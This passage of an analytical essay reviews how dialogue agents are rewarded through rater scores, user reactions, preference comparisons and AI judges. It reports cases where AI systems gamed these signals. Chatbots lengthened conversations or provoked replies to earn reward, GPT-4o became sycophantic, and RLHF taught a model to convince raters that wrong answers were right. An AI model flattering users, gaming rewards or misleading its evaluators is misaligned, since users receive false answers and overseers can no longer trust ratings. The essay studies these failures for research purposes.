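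Its results in the simulation make that explanation less likely. Q-learning earned an average total of −6.54, while always choosing the reply with the highest predicted score earned −6.46, so Q-learning hadn't found a plan that collected more reward. But it had learned to choose different replies, often stating a fact or opening a new subject where the other version would have said something generic. Users may have liked this variety even if the chatbot wasn't looking ahead.

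The advantage also did not last. In two further tests, the team compared Q-learning only with reinforcement learning on users' ratings. Q-learning scored lower in one (2.92 against 3.06) and about the same in the other (3.06 against 3.03). If we pool all three tests, weighted by precision, the difference between the two versions is almost zero. Serban and colleagues suggest that fewer children used the chatbot once the summer holidays ended, and that adults were less tolerant of its riskier replies. That may be true, but they had no data on users' ages to check it.

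The researchers describe the choice between the two kinds of feedback as a trade-off between bias and variance. Workers' scores are plentiful and fairly stable, but they measure something other than satisfaction with a whole conversation. Users' ratings measure that satisfaction directly, but they are scarce and vary for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's choices, such as speech recognition errors.

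### Raters and users of the Google Assistant

In *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning*, Cohen, Ryu and colleagues (2022) tested planning in a program that talked about animals with Google Assistant users. A conversation began when a user asked a question such as what a lion sounds like. Several sources proposed sounds, facts, quizzes and questions, and the program built each reply by picking one utterance at a time.

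A dozen raters had about 20,000 conversations with an earlier version, averaging three replies per conversation, with one to four utterances per reply. They then scored each utterance, and up to 30 alternatives to it, from −3 to 7. They could not give a zero, so they had to decide whether each utterance was good or bad. They gave negative scores to utterances that ignored the user's question, were out of context or repeated earlier content, and positive scores to those that fitted the conversation. This score resembles DeepMind's label for relevance, with a finer scale and no explicit test of truth.

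The supervised version learned from about 1.5 million scores and picked the utterance that raters would score highest at that moment. Reinforcement learning could use only the roughly 150,000 scores for utterances that the program had actually said, because only these had a recorded continuation. It trained a network Q to satisfy

Q(x, a) = r + γ max Q(x′, a′),

where x is the conversation so far, a is the utterance, r is its score, x′ is the conversation at the next choice, and the maximum is over the candidates a′ available there. Suppose the question "Which animal do you want to hear about next?" scores 2, and the best candidate at the next choice has a value of 6. With a discount factor of 0.95, the question is worth 2 + 0.95 × 6 = 7.7. A fact that scores 4 but leads to a next choice worth only 3 has a value of 6.85, so the program asks the question. With only a few dozen candidates at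 each choice, the program can compare them all in this way.

The team built eight versions. Some read the conversation with a recurrent network, which processes it in order, and others with a transformer. "Continuous" versions estimated future value by searching the whole space of sentence representations, including points that matched no available utterance. "Conservative" versions discouraged high values for choices that the earlier version of the program would seldom have made. The end-to-end version was also conservative, and it trained the language network together with the value estimate.

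Raters held 200 conversations with each version and rated each one as a whole on the same scale. The researchers then tested all eight versions on real users in December 2021 and January 2022. The last three columns show changes relative to the supervised transformer, which raters scored at 5.67.

| Version | γ | Raters | Conversation length | Positive feedback | Negative feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
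| End-to-end | 0.8 | 6.53 | −0.7% | −6% | +27% |
| Recurrent, conservative | 0.9 | 6.48 | +3.6% | +42% | −7% |
| Recurrent, continuous | 0.9 | 6.04 | +14% | −20% | +1% |
| Transformer, continuous | 0.9 | 5.86 | +18% | +6.8% | −14% |
| Transformer | 0.95 | 5.71 | +23% | +9.7% | +8.6% |
| Transformer, conservative | 0.9 | 5.58 | +19% | +0.4% | −7.7% |
| Transformer, continuous and conservative | 0.9 | 5.46 | +8.9% | +5.8% | +15% |
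| Recurrent | 0.95 | 5.17 | +30% | +32% | −18% |

The version raters liked most did poorly with users, while the one they liked least, the plain recurrent version, had the longest conversations and the largest fall in negative feedback. Google then put the recurrent version into general use. (The researchers' table gives the increase in its conversation length as 30%, and their text gives 32%.) Across the eight versions, raters' opinions and conversation length had a rank correlation of −0.74.

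Cohen and colleagues suggest that raters favour what seems good at the moment, since the highest-rated versions had lower discount factors. The recurrent and end-to-end versions fit this explanation. But among the transformers, lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.9 and making the program conservative slightly reduced the rating, from 5.71 to 5.58. The versions differ in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the discount factor.

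The team also suggests that raters' opinions varied too much to be reliable. The spread was large, at 2.29 points for the plain recurrent version and 1.44 for the end-to-end one. But if these are standard deviations over 200 conversations, the averages have standard errors of about 0.16 and 0.10, and the gap of 1.36 is far too large to be due to chance. The gap could still reflect the tastes of a few people if a small group did all the rating. I think the raters and the users probably did want different things, because a rater is paid to continue a conversation even after it becomes awkward, while a user can leave.

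### Was the program planning?

The plain recurrent version behaved much as a planner would. It ended 20% more of its turns with a question than the supervised version did. In one conversation, after a user declined an offer, it asked her to choose the next animal, which she did. At the same point, the supervised version went back to animal sounds. Overall, users' refusals of the program's offers rose by 112% and cooperative answers by 8%, yet users thanked the program more often and told it to stop less often. The researchers interpret the refusals as a drawback of finding out what users want.

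These results support the reply to the objection. The raters had scored only single utterances, but the program still learned to make choices that helped later in the conversation. The comparison somewhat favored the supervised version, which had ten times as many scores to learn from and used a different network to read the conversation, yet the version that looked ahead did better with users.

The longer conversations may have a simpler explanation. If most scores are positive, every further utterance adds to the total, so the program can raise its total by keeping the user talking, whatever the topic. If every utterance scored 5, an endless conversation would be worth 5/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. That is 25 when γ is 0.8, 50 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.95. The two versions with a discount factor of 0.95 did have the longest conversations, and the one with 0.8 had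 the shortest. This is the "positive circuits" problem that Knox and Stone found when people trained agents with praise.

Conversation length is a doubtful measure of quality. A user who asks how a lion sounds has what she wanted after one reply. Ending more turns with a question lengthens conversations almost automatically. In *SpeakRL*, the booking agent completed more tasks in fewer turns. Thanks and complaints are better evidence, though they were much rarer than other replies. The raters look less mistaken by that measure, because the conservative recurrent version, which they placed second, received the largest increase in positive feedback and somewhat less negative feedback, with hardly any increase in length.

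None of the live measures tests whether the program's statements were true. A user might thank it for a false fact about lions. The program had little influence on their accuracy, because it chose among utterances that came from structured data or quoted a source. The experiment is therefore evidence about how to order a conversation, but not about whether planning affects how correct an agent's answers are.

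### Comparing whole conversations

Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that labels on intermediate turns can be badly misleading, because the quality of a turn depends on what the agent does afterwards. A chatbot that asks for more details, for example, has done well only if it then uses them. The researchers therefore collect preferences between two complete conversations with the same starting point, so that raters can see whether a question was worth asking.

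Their method, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), trains a network to predict which of two finished conversations a judge would prefer. A second network estimates, at each turn, how likely the conversation is to win such a comparison. If we ignore a penalty for straying too far from the original agent, a turn's credit is its advantage, meaning how much it raises the chance of winning. If the agent normally wins half the time and a question raises its chance to 60%, the question gets a credit of 0.1. A bad turn can receive negative credit even in a conversation that ends well, which wouldn't happen if each turn got an equal share of one final rating.

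In these comparisons, the current agent competes against itself. MTPO searches for a policy that no other policy would beat more than half the time, known as a Nash equilibrium. This avoids the Bradley-Terry assumption that each conversation has a single utility, which fails if people prefer conversation A to B, B to C and C to A.

The researchers tested the method on simulated lessons. One language model played a teacher and another a student, who might prefer discussion, lectures or practical work. The teacher didn't know the student's preference, so it had reason to find out before explaining much. For comparison, the researchers trained other teachers on preferences between two replies at a single turn, though they still instructed the judge to consider each reply's effect on the whole conversation. Google's Gemini Ultra, a large language model, supplied the preferences and also judged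 1,000 conversations for each comparison below.

| Which teacher the judge preferred | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF on whole conversations, over standard RLHF on single replies | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO, over standard RLHF on single replies | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO, over standard RLHF on whole conversations | 71.2% | 86.1% |

The first row is the fairest test of the labels, because both agents were trained with standard RLHF and only the unit of comparison changed. Comparing whole conversations worked better for both model sizes, but only slightly better for the smaller one, so much of MTPO's success with the smaller model must come from its algorithm.

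Zhang and colleagues continued conversations before judging clarifying questions, and Lang and colleagues trained a teacher on similar labels. A program continued the conversation from each of two replies, and the judge compared the endings. A smaller judge still preferred standard RLHF on whole conversations in 59% of cases. The researchers say this is partly because the labels become outdated. A question may have been useless when the agent ignored the answers, but once the agent learns to use them, the old label is wrong. Correctness labels are less vulnerable to this, since "No" is a false answer about the purple rocket however well the agent behaves later.

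No human raters took part, and the researchers treated agreement with Gemini Ultra as the goal. Comparing two long conversations is hard, and these results don't show whether people would do it consistently. The judge's instructions also covered qualities other than whether the student understood the topic, such as clarity, enthusiasm and participation, so a teacher who explained the periodic table pleasantly but incorrectly might have scored well.

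In a second experiment, where success was easier to measure, a simulated car dealer tried to sell at the highest price. MTPO learned from comparisons that usually favoured the conversation with the higher price. It averaged 58.6, against 58.4 for an agent rewarded with the price itself. Comparisons of whole conversations can therefore replace a numerical reward with little loss, at least when the comparisons are plentiful and follow a clear goal.

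### Assigning credit from the outcome

Other researchers have adapted direct preference optimisation to longer interactions. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on conversations with language models, describes one version for agents that take several turns to complete a task (DMPO) and another for repeated rounds of training (M-DPO). It also describes M-KTO, which builds on a method that needs only a verdict of good or bad on each attempt rather than a comparison of two attempts. These methods apply preferences to whole interactions, but somebody or something still has to judge how each interaction went.

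A known right answer can supply that judgement. CIGAsk's reward for information uses the final goal to assign credit to a single question. *World Potential Model* instead used a language model to judge progress. Neither approach suits a conversation whose purpose becomes clear only as it proceeds, which is common when people improvise requests in the Playhouse.

Without such help, final verdicts provide little information about any one turn. MILABOT's user ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4. Suppose asking a certain question raises the final rating by 0.2 on average. The team would need about 400 rated conversations with the question and 400 without it for that difference to be twice its standard error. It had 4,340 rated conversations in all to judge every choice the chatbot made, which is the scarcity that DeepMind's researchers worried about.

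The methods ask different things of raters:

| Source of reward | What a person has to do |
|---|---|
| Scores added up by reinforcement learning | Read the conversation so far and score each utterance |
| Final rating | Take part in a conversation, or read all of it, and give one verdict |
| Preference between conversations | Read two complete conversations and choose one |
| Known answer | Supply the answer before training starts |

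A rater who labels each of an agent's ten turns in a conversation as correct and relevant, or not, provides up to ten bits of information. A rater who compares two such conversations reads twice as much and provides at most one bit, so labels on turns can yield 20 times as much information for the same amount of reading. But if raters consistently undervalue the agent's questions, much of that information may not reflect how well the agent plans a conversation.

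I would therefore use labels on single turns to judge whether statements are correct, and verdicts on finished conversations to judge whether questions and changes of subject were worthwhile. A rater can label a statement's correctness straight away because its truth doesn't depend on how the conversation ends. The value of a question or a change of subject often depends on what follows, so a verdict on the whole conversation is better evidence of it. One rater could provide both judgements in a single reading, but the developer would then have to decide how many false statements a successful conversation may contain.

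## Can users' reactions or AI judges replace paid raters?

A user knows what she wanted from a conversation, while a paid rater has to work it out. She is already taking part, so her opinion costs the developer little. But she may not want to give it after every conversation, and she can't always tell whether an answer was true.

### Asking only when in doubt

Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, tried to ask less often. Their system gave callers information about restaurants in Cambridge. When a dialogue ended, it could ask the caller whether she had found everything she was looking for. The agent's reward was

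reward = 20 × success − number of turns,

where success is 1 or 0. This formula puts a price on clarifying questions. An extra turn costs 1, so a question is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by more than 1/20, or 5 percentage points. In the earlier calculation with the two balls, that is a c of 0.05.

To avoid asking every caller, the researchers trained a reward model to predict her verdict. A network first condensed each dialogue into 64 numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts new cases from similar earlier ones, then estimated the probability of success as

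P(success) = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²)).

Here μ is the model's estimate for the dialogue, which is positive if success is likely, and σ² is its uncertainty about that estimate. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result to a probability. After a short initial period, the system asked the caller only if this probability was between 0.15 and 0.85. Otherwise it used its own prediction. If μ is 1.5 and there is no uncertainty, the probability is 93%, so the system doesn't ask. If σ² rises to 3 because few similar dialogues have ratings, the probability falls to 77%, so it asks.

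The team trained three copies of the system on 850 dialogues each and needed ratings for only 454 of the 2,550. In the last 350 dialogues of training, callers reported success 90.9% of the time, against 87.1% for a system that learned from every caller's rating. Su and colleagues attribute this advantage to the Gaussian process, which reduces the effect of careless ratings by weighing each one against the ratings of similar dialogues.

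The callers, who were paid online workers with assigned tasks such as finding an expensive English restaurant and getting its phone number and address, did make errors. In one example, the caller forgot to ask for the address but still reported success. Another version of the system learned only from dialogues in which the caller's verdict matched the assigned task, and it needed about 700 dialogues to get 500 usable ones. People who really need a restaurant might judge more carefully, but they might also hang up before rating the call.

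Asking callers for a rating only when the reward model is in doubt misses the errors it makes when it is confident. Callers considered 204 of the 2,096 dialogues without a query to be failures, but the reward model classified only 52% of those 204 as failures. The agent therefore received the reward for success in about 98 failed dialogues. The researchers could count these errors because they had the callers' ratings. In ordinary use, nobody would have asked for those ratings, so they could not have been used to correct the reward model.

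### Learning from what the user does next

Users also react without being asked. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) used 3.1 million utterances by BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta, and users' replies to them. They labelled each utterance good or bad based on how the user responded. In one version, an utterance was good if the user replied at all. In others, the reply had to be long, or a program had to classify it as positive or joyful.

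A network learned to predict each label from the conversation so far. The chatbot then generated 20 candidate replies at each turn and used the one with the highest prediction. Crowdworkers compared these replies with the original chatbot's, and GPT-3.5 classified their content. The "lead" below is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost.

| Reaction the chatbot aimed for | Lead | Seeks information | Off topic | Controversial | Unfriendly |
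|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 32.5% | 11.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply | −1.0 | 47.5% | 16.0% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 46.0% | 15.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| At least 5 words, not negative | +8.5 | 60.0% | 14.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 49.0% | 12.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Optimizing the chatbot to get any user reply made it more controversial without making crowdworkers like it more. Pang and colleagues suggest that it provoked users into answering. The evidence for this harm is not very strong. The percentages move in steps of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 chatbot replies per version. If so, the rise in controversial replies is a little under two standard errors, and the rise in unfriendly ones is only about one. The evidence is stronger that optimizing for joy made controversial replies less common, a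 drop of about two and a half standard errors.

All these signals also encouraged the chatbot to ask questions. In the version that aimed for non-negative replies from users, 8% of the chatbot's utterances asked for off-topic information, up from 3%. A polite user may answer such a question at length, which counts in the question's favour, whereas a rater judging relevance would reject the question. The Google Assistant program had a similar incentive to ask questions.

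The chatbot could only choose among 20 replies it was already likely to give. Reinforcement learning would let it search much more widely for ways to provoke a reaction, and the researchers warn that their imperfect classifiers might then be easy to exploit. They also didn't measure whether the replies were true.

### WildReward: grading the next message

A user's next message sometimes contains a verdict on the reply, such as "That's wrong" or "Thanks, that works". In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on such messages from WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots. But in a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no clear opinion of the previous reply, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

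A language model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted the messages into five levels:

| The user's next message | Level | Grade for the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the reply | Explicit rejection | 1 |
| Points out a mistake | Error correction | 2 |
| Gives no clear verdict | Neutral ambiguity | Left out |
| Takes up the reply, for instance with a related question | Positive engagement | 3 |
| Expresses satisfaction | Explicit satisfaction | 4 |

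The researchers recovered some of the neutral cases. If a user praised a reply within two turns and was still on the same subject, the researchers counted the reply in between as good too. They checked 20 examples and found this reasonable in 90% of them. After leaving out the remaining neutral cases, they had about 186,000 graded replies.

Training used ordinal regression, which predicts the position of a case on an ordered scale. For each reply, the network estimates the probability that the grade y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss is

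L = −Σ [I(y > k) log P(y > k) + (1 − I(y > k)) log(1 − P(y > k))],

where k runs from 1 to 3 and I(y > k) is 1 if the actual grade is above k and 0 otherwise. The reward is then

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3).

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. The reward treats the step from rejection to correction as equal to the step from engagement to satisfaction, because each adds at most 1, although training doesn't require the steps to be equal.

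This kind of reward can be compared across conversations, unlike a Bradley-Terry utility trained only on pairs of replies to the same request. It also requires no paid comparisons. On the hard cases in RM-Bench, a test in which the worse answer can have the more attractive style, WildReward chose the better answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On the older RewardBench, WildReward scored 86.0% and the best conventional model scored 95.1%.

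Peng and colleagues then used WildReward to train an 8-billion-parameter language model. The model wrote eight answers to each request, and DPO made the highest-scoring answer more probable relative to the lowest. The model's score rose from 55.7% to 63.5% on Arena Hard, an automatic test meant to reflect people's preferences, and from 83.6% to 87.9% on school mathematics problems. The researchers didn't try reinforcement learning, which they considered too expensive and hard to stabilise.

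A small number of misleading reactions could badly damage the reward model. Users often object when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request, and the team found and corrected 572 such cases, about 0.3% of the data. Without this correction, the smaller version of WildReward rightly preferred a refusal in 28.5% of cases, compared with 90.4% with it. However, the correction also made the model worse at judging responses to harmless requests, where it preferred the helpful answer to a refusal in 72% of cases, compared with 97% without the correction.

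There was no comparable correction for other true answers that users dislike. For example, if a user is sure there is a purple rocket in the room and the agent correctly says "No", she may tell it to look again, and the grader may mark the answer as an error.

Clarifying questions fit the five levels poorly. If the agent asks "The white or the red one?" and the user answers "The red one," the answer is neither praise nor a complaint. If the grader treats the answer as engagement, the question gets a 3 whether or not the agent needed to ask it. If the grader treats the answer as neutral, the question is left out of the data. The published results don't separate clarifying questions from other replies, so they don't show which outcome is more common.

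### Does a satisfied user have a correct answer?

Users' satisfaction tracks correctness best when they can check the answer. A programmer who runs faulty code soon sees that it fails, but a person who asks about a purple rocket may thank the agent for a false "No". The mathematics result suggests that users' reactions contain some information about correctness. It doesn't show how well users detect errors on subjects they don't understand.

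The best-known failure of user feedback involved GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025. After an update, users complained that it had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered them and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI considered this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025).

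The thumbs data may not have been the only cause. The same update changed how the model used memory and more recent information, and OpenAI initially thought that all the changes together had caused the problem. The episode is also only indirect evidence about correctness, because a sycophantic answer can still be true.

OpenAI gives promising models to a small number of users and compares measures that include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report published by DeepLearning.AI, says that some testers had found the updated model slightly "off", but positive results from users persuaded OpenAI to release it. If training on user ratings teaches a model to flatter people, a test based on the same kind of rating will tend to count the flattery as an improvement.

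In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help if users eventually tire of flattery, but it won't help when they never discover that an answer is false.

### How do AI judges compare with crowdworkers?

A language model can judge far more dialogue than people can, and its ratings don't depend on the user's mood. In their study of film recommendations, Siro and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same instructions and examples as the crowdworkers, then compared both sets of ratings with experts' ratings of how satisfied the user would be. The table shows the correlations.

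| | Without the user's next message | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: crowdworkers | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Relevance: GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Usefulness: crowdworkers | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Usefulness: GPT-3.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

The researchers conclude that language models are good at judging relevance and people at judging usefulness. With only 100 replies, the gaps on relevance could easily be chance. The gap on usefulness when raters could see the user's next message is harder to attribute to chance. Seeing that message helped people but not GPT-3.5. Like the crowdworkers, GPT-3.5 tended to score an irrelevant recommendation highly if the user accepted it. Nobody in this study rated correctness, and GPT-3.5 is far weaker than the models available in 2026.

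In the BlenderBot study, GPT-3.5 often disagreed with experts on individual cases when it had to choose the better of two replies, although its averages broadly agreed with those of crowdworkers. It matched the experts more than 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions about a single reply, such as whether the reply was off topic. That figure overstates how well GPT-3.5 judges, because only about 12% of the original chatbot's replies were off topic.

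### A judge that listens

Researchers have tested newer AI judges on speech, where an agent can fail by talking at the wrong moment. *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model for conversations in which both sides can talk at once. The model takes a recording with each speaker on a separate track and writes one analysis of the content and another of the timing. It then scores the conversation 1 if both content and timing are acceptable and 0 otherwise.

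Like DeepMind's rule, this score requires two qualities at once, but here they are good timing and good content. Timing faults include interrupting a user who has only paused, stopping when she says "uh-huh", leaving a long silence, and continuing to talk when she tries to interrupt. A typical content fault is continuing to use an old detail after the user has corrected it. The judge checks whether a reply is appropriate and consistent with the conversation but doesn't separately check facts, so a plausible false answer could pass.

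The researchers trained an existing audio model in three stages. It first learned to recognise speakers, overlaps and pauses, then to imitate written analyses by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and finally, through reinforcement learning, to give the correct score. The researchers used 6,361 artificial dialogues, into which language models had inserted particular mistakes, and 389 real ones labelled by people.

In the main test on real agents, trained participants talked with commercial voice assistants and tried to produce roughly equal numbers of good and bad exchanges. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label.

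| Judge | Artificial dialogues | People talking with real agents |
|---|---|---|
| Trained judge | 98.5% | 77.3% |
| Trained judge without real dialogues | 97.5% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.7% | 61.4% |

The second column covers only 44 dialogues. The trained judge got 34 of them right and GPT-4o got 30, so the trained judge's lead could be luck. Removing the real dialogues from training had a larger effect, with nine fewer correct judgments. Without them, the judge was almost perfect on artificial mistakes but little better than a coin toss on real ones. Much of its accuracy on real mistakes seems to come from a fairly small number of human labels.

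On 53 conversations between people, most of which went smoothly, GPT-4o's labels matched the human labels 92% of the time, but its F1, averaged over the good and bad classes, was only 0.65. In one example, an assistant cut in before the user had finished, but GPT-4o's evaluation listed no notable interruptions and Gemini 2.5 Pro's described the exchange as "immediate and natural".

These commercial models date from 2024 and 2025 and weren't trained specifically for the task, so newer ones may do better. Chen and colleagues haven't used their judge to train an agent by reinforcement learning, where the agent could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

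### SIMA 2: Gemini as setter and judge

DeepMind later replaced more of the human work with AI. *SIMA 2* describes a self-improvement stage in which Google's Gemini models generate the requests and judge the results. The agent is also a Gemini model, trained on recordings of people playing games.

One Gemini model looks at the current state of the game and proposes a task the agent can probably achieve. After the agent tries it, another Gemini model watches the video and scores the whole attempt from 0 to 100. Its rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success, and the agent trains on its scored attempts. The team reports that the agent can learn new skills this way in a game it has never played.

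This reward doesn't replace the 2022 marks on speech. Gemini gives each attempt a single score, based on a video and the instruction, and doesn't separately score anything the agent says. If the agent is told to find a campfire and truthfully says it has found one, the reward is for finding the campfire.

The agent does earn rewards for what it says in an earlier stage of reinforcement learning, which uses the questions with prepared answers described above. It learned its more conversational habits by imitation. Gemini Pro wrote dialogue and reasoning to accompany a fairly small set of successful recordings, and the agent learned to produce similar text while it played. The team says that SIMA 2 can ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous, but describes no reward for asking good ones. DeepMind has therefore found substitutes for raters to judge tasks and factual answers but,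 on this description, not to judge clarifying questions.

Gemini's judgments also depend on people, because the team adjusted the rubric until Gemini's scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of attempts. Human verdicts and comparisons helped calibrate the reward models as well as evaluate agents.

### Persuasive mistakes

Training a model with RLHF can make paid raters more likely to accept its wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a language model's answers were correct. After ordinary RLHF training, the model was no better at the tasks but was better at convincing people that it was right. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a set of reading questions and by 18.3% on programming problems. The developers hadn't asked the model to deceive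 anyone, but it had learned what earned a high reward.

A short calculation shows why such training can look successful. Suppose an agent is right with probability p, and raters accept correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. The share of answers they accept is

p × t + (1 − p) × f.

Suppose an agent is right half the time, and raters accept 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. They then accept 60% of all its answers. If the agent becomes more persuasive and raters accept 50% of its wrong answers, they accept 70% overall, although it is right no more often. The overall rate would also have reached 70% if raters had still accepted 30% of wrong answers and the agent had been right two thirds of the time. A developer who sees only the raters' verdicts can't distinguish the two cases.

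This matters more for an agent that explains itself than for the short utterances in DeepMind's house, because a confident explanation can make a wrong answer harder to reject. An answer like "Two" contains no argument, and a rater can check it by counting the chairs in the recording.

AI judges can also be misled, especially if they learned from people's preferences. In the reading experiment, the model was trained on an automatic reward function based on Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. Wen and colleagues found that this training made the model more persuasive but not more accurate, so the reward function was evidently not rewarding correct answers reliably. Some AI judges may be harder to mislead, because a strong language model could read the whole passage or run the program, which a person may not have time to do.

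A judge of either kind is harder to fool if it has the right answer. AskBench's judge, for example, can compare the model's final answer with the known one instead of deciding whether the explanation sounds convincing. This protection isn't available in open conversation, where nobody has written the answer in advance.

### Which judgements still need people?

People are still needed to check claims that have no reference answer and that the user can't verify. These raters need enough time and access to the evidence. Someone rating an agent in a simulated house may have to see more of the room than the agent did, and someone rating a long answer may have to consult the sources. Quick human judgments of how convincing an answer sounds are the least useful to keep, and they are also the easiest to automate.

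The user is the best judge of whether a clarifying question was worth her time, but a reply is weak evidence that it was. It would be better to ask her occasionally, after the task is finished, whether the agent should have gone ahead without asking. She can answer that even if she can't tell whether everything the agent said was true.

Developers also need human labels to test their AI judges, preferably on real conversations. They can save labour by sending people the cases the judge is least certain about. In one test, WildReward gave the two answers scores more than 0.2 apart in about half the pairs, and it chose correctly in 87% of those. Its accuracy on all the pairs was about 78%, so it must have been right on fewer than 70% of the close ones, where a person's judgement would help most.

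Some checks should still be random, because a judge can be confident and wrong. The restaurant system accepted about 98 failures among the 2,096 dialogues in which it hadn't asked for a rating. A random check of 100 of those dialogues would have found about five failures.
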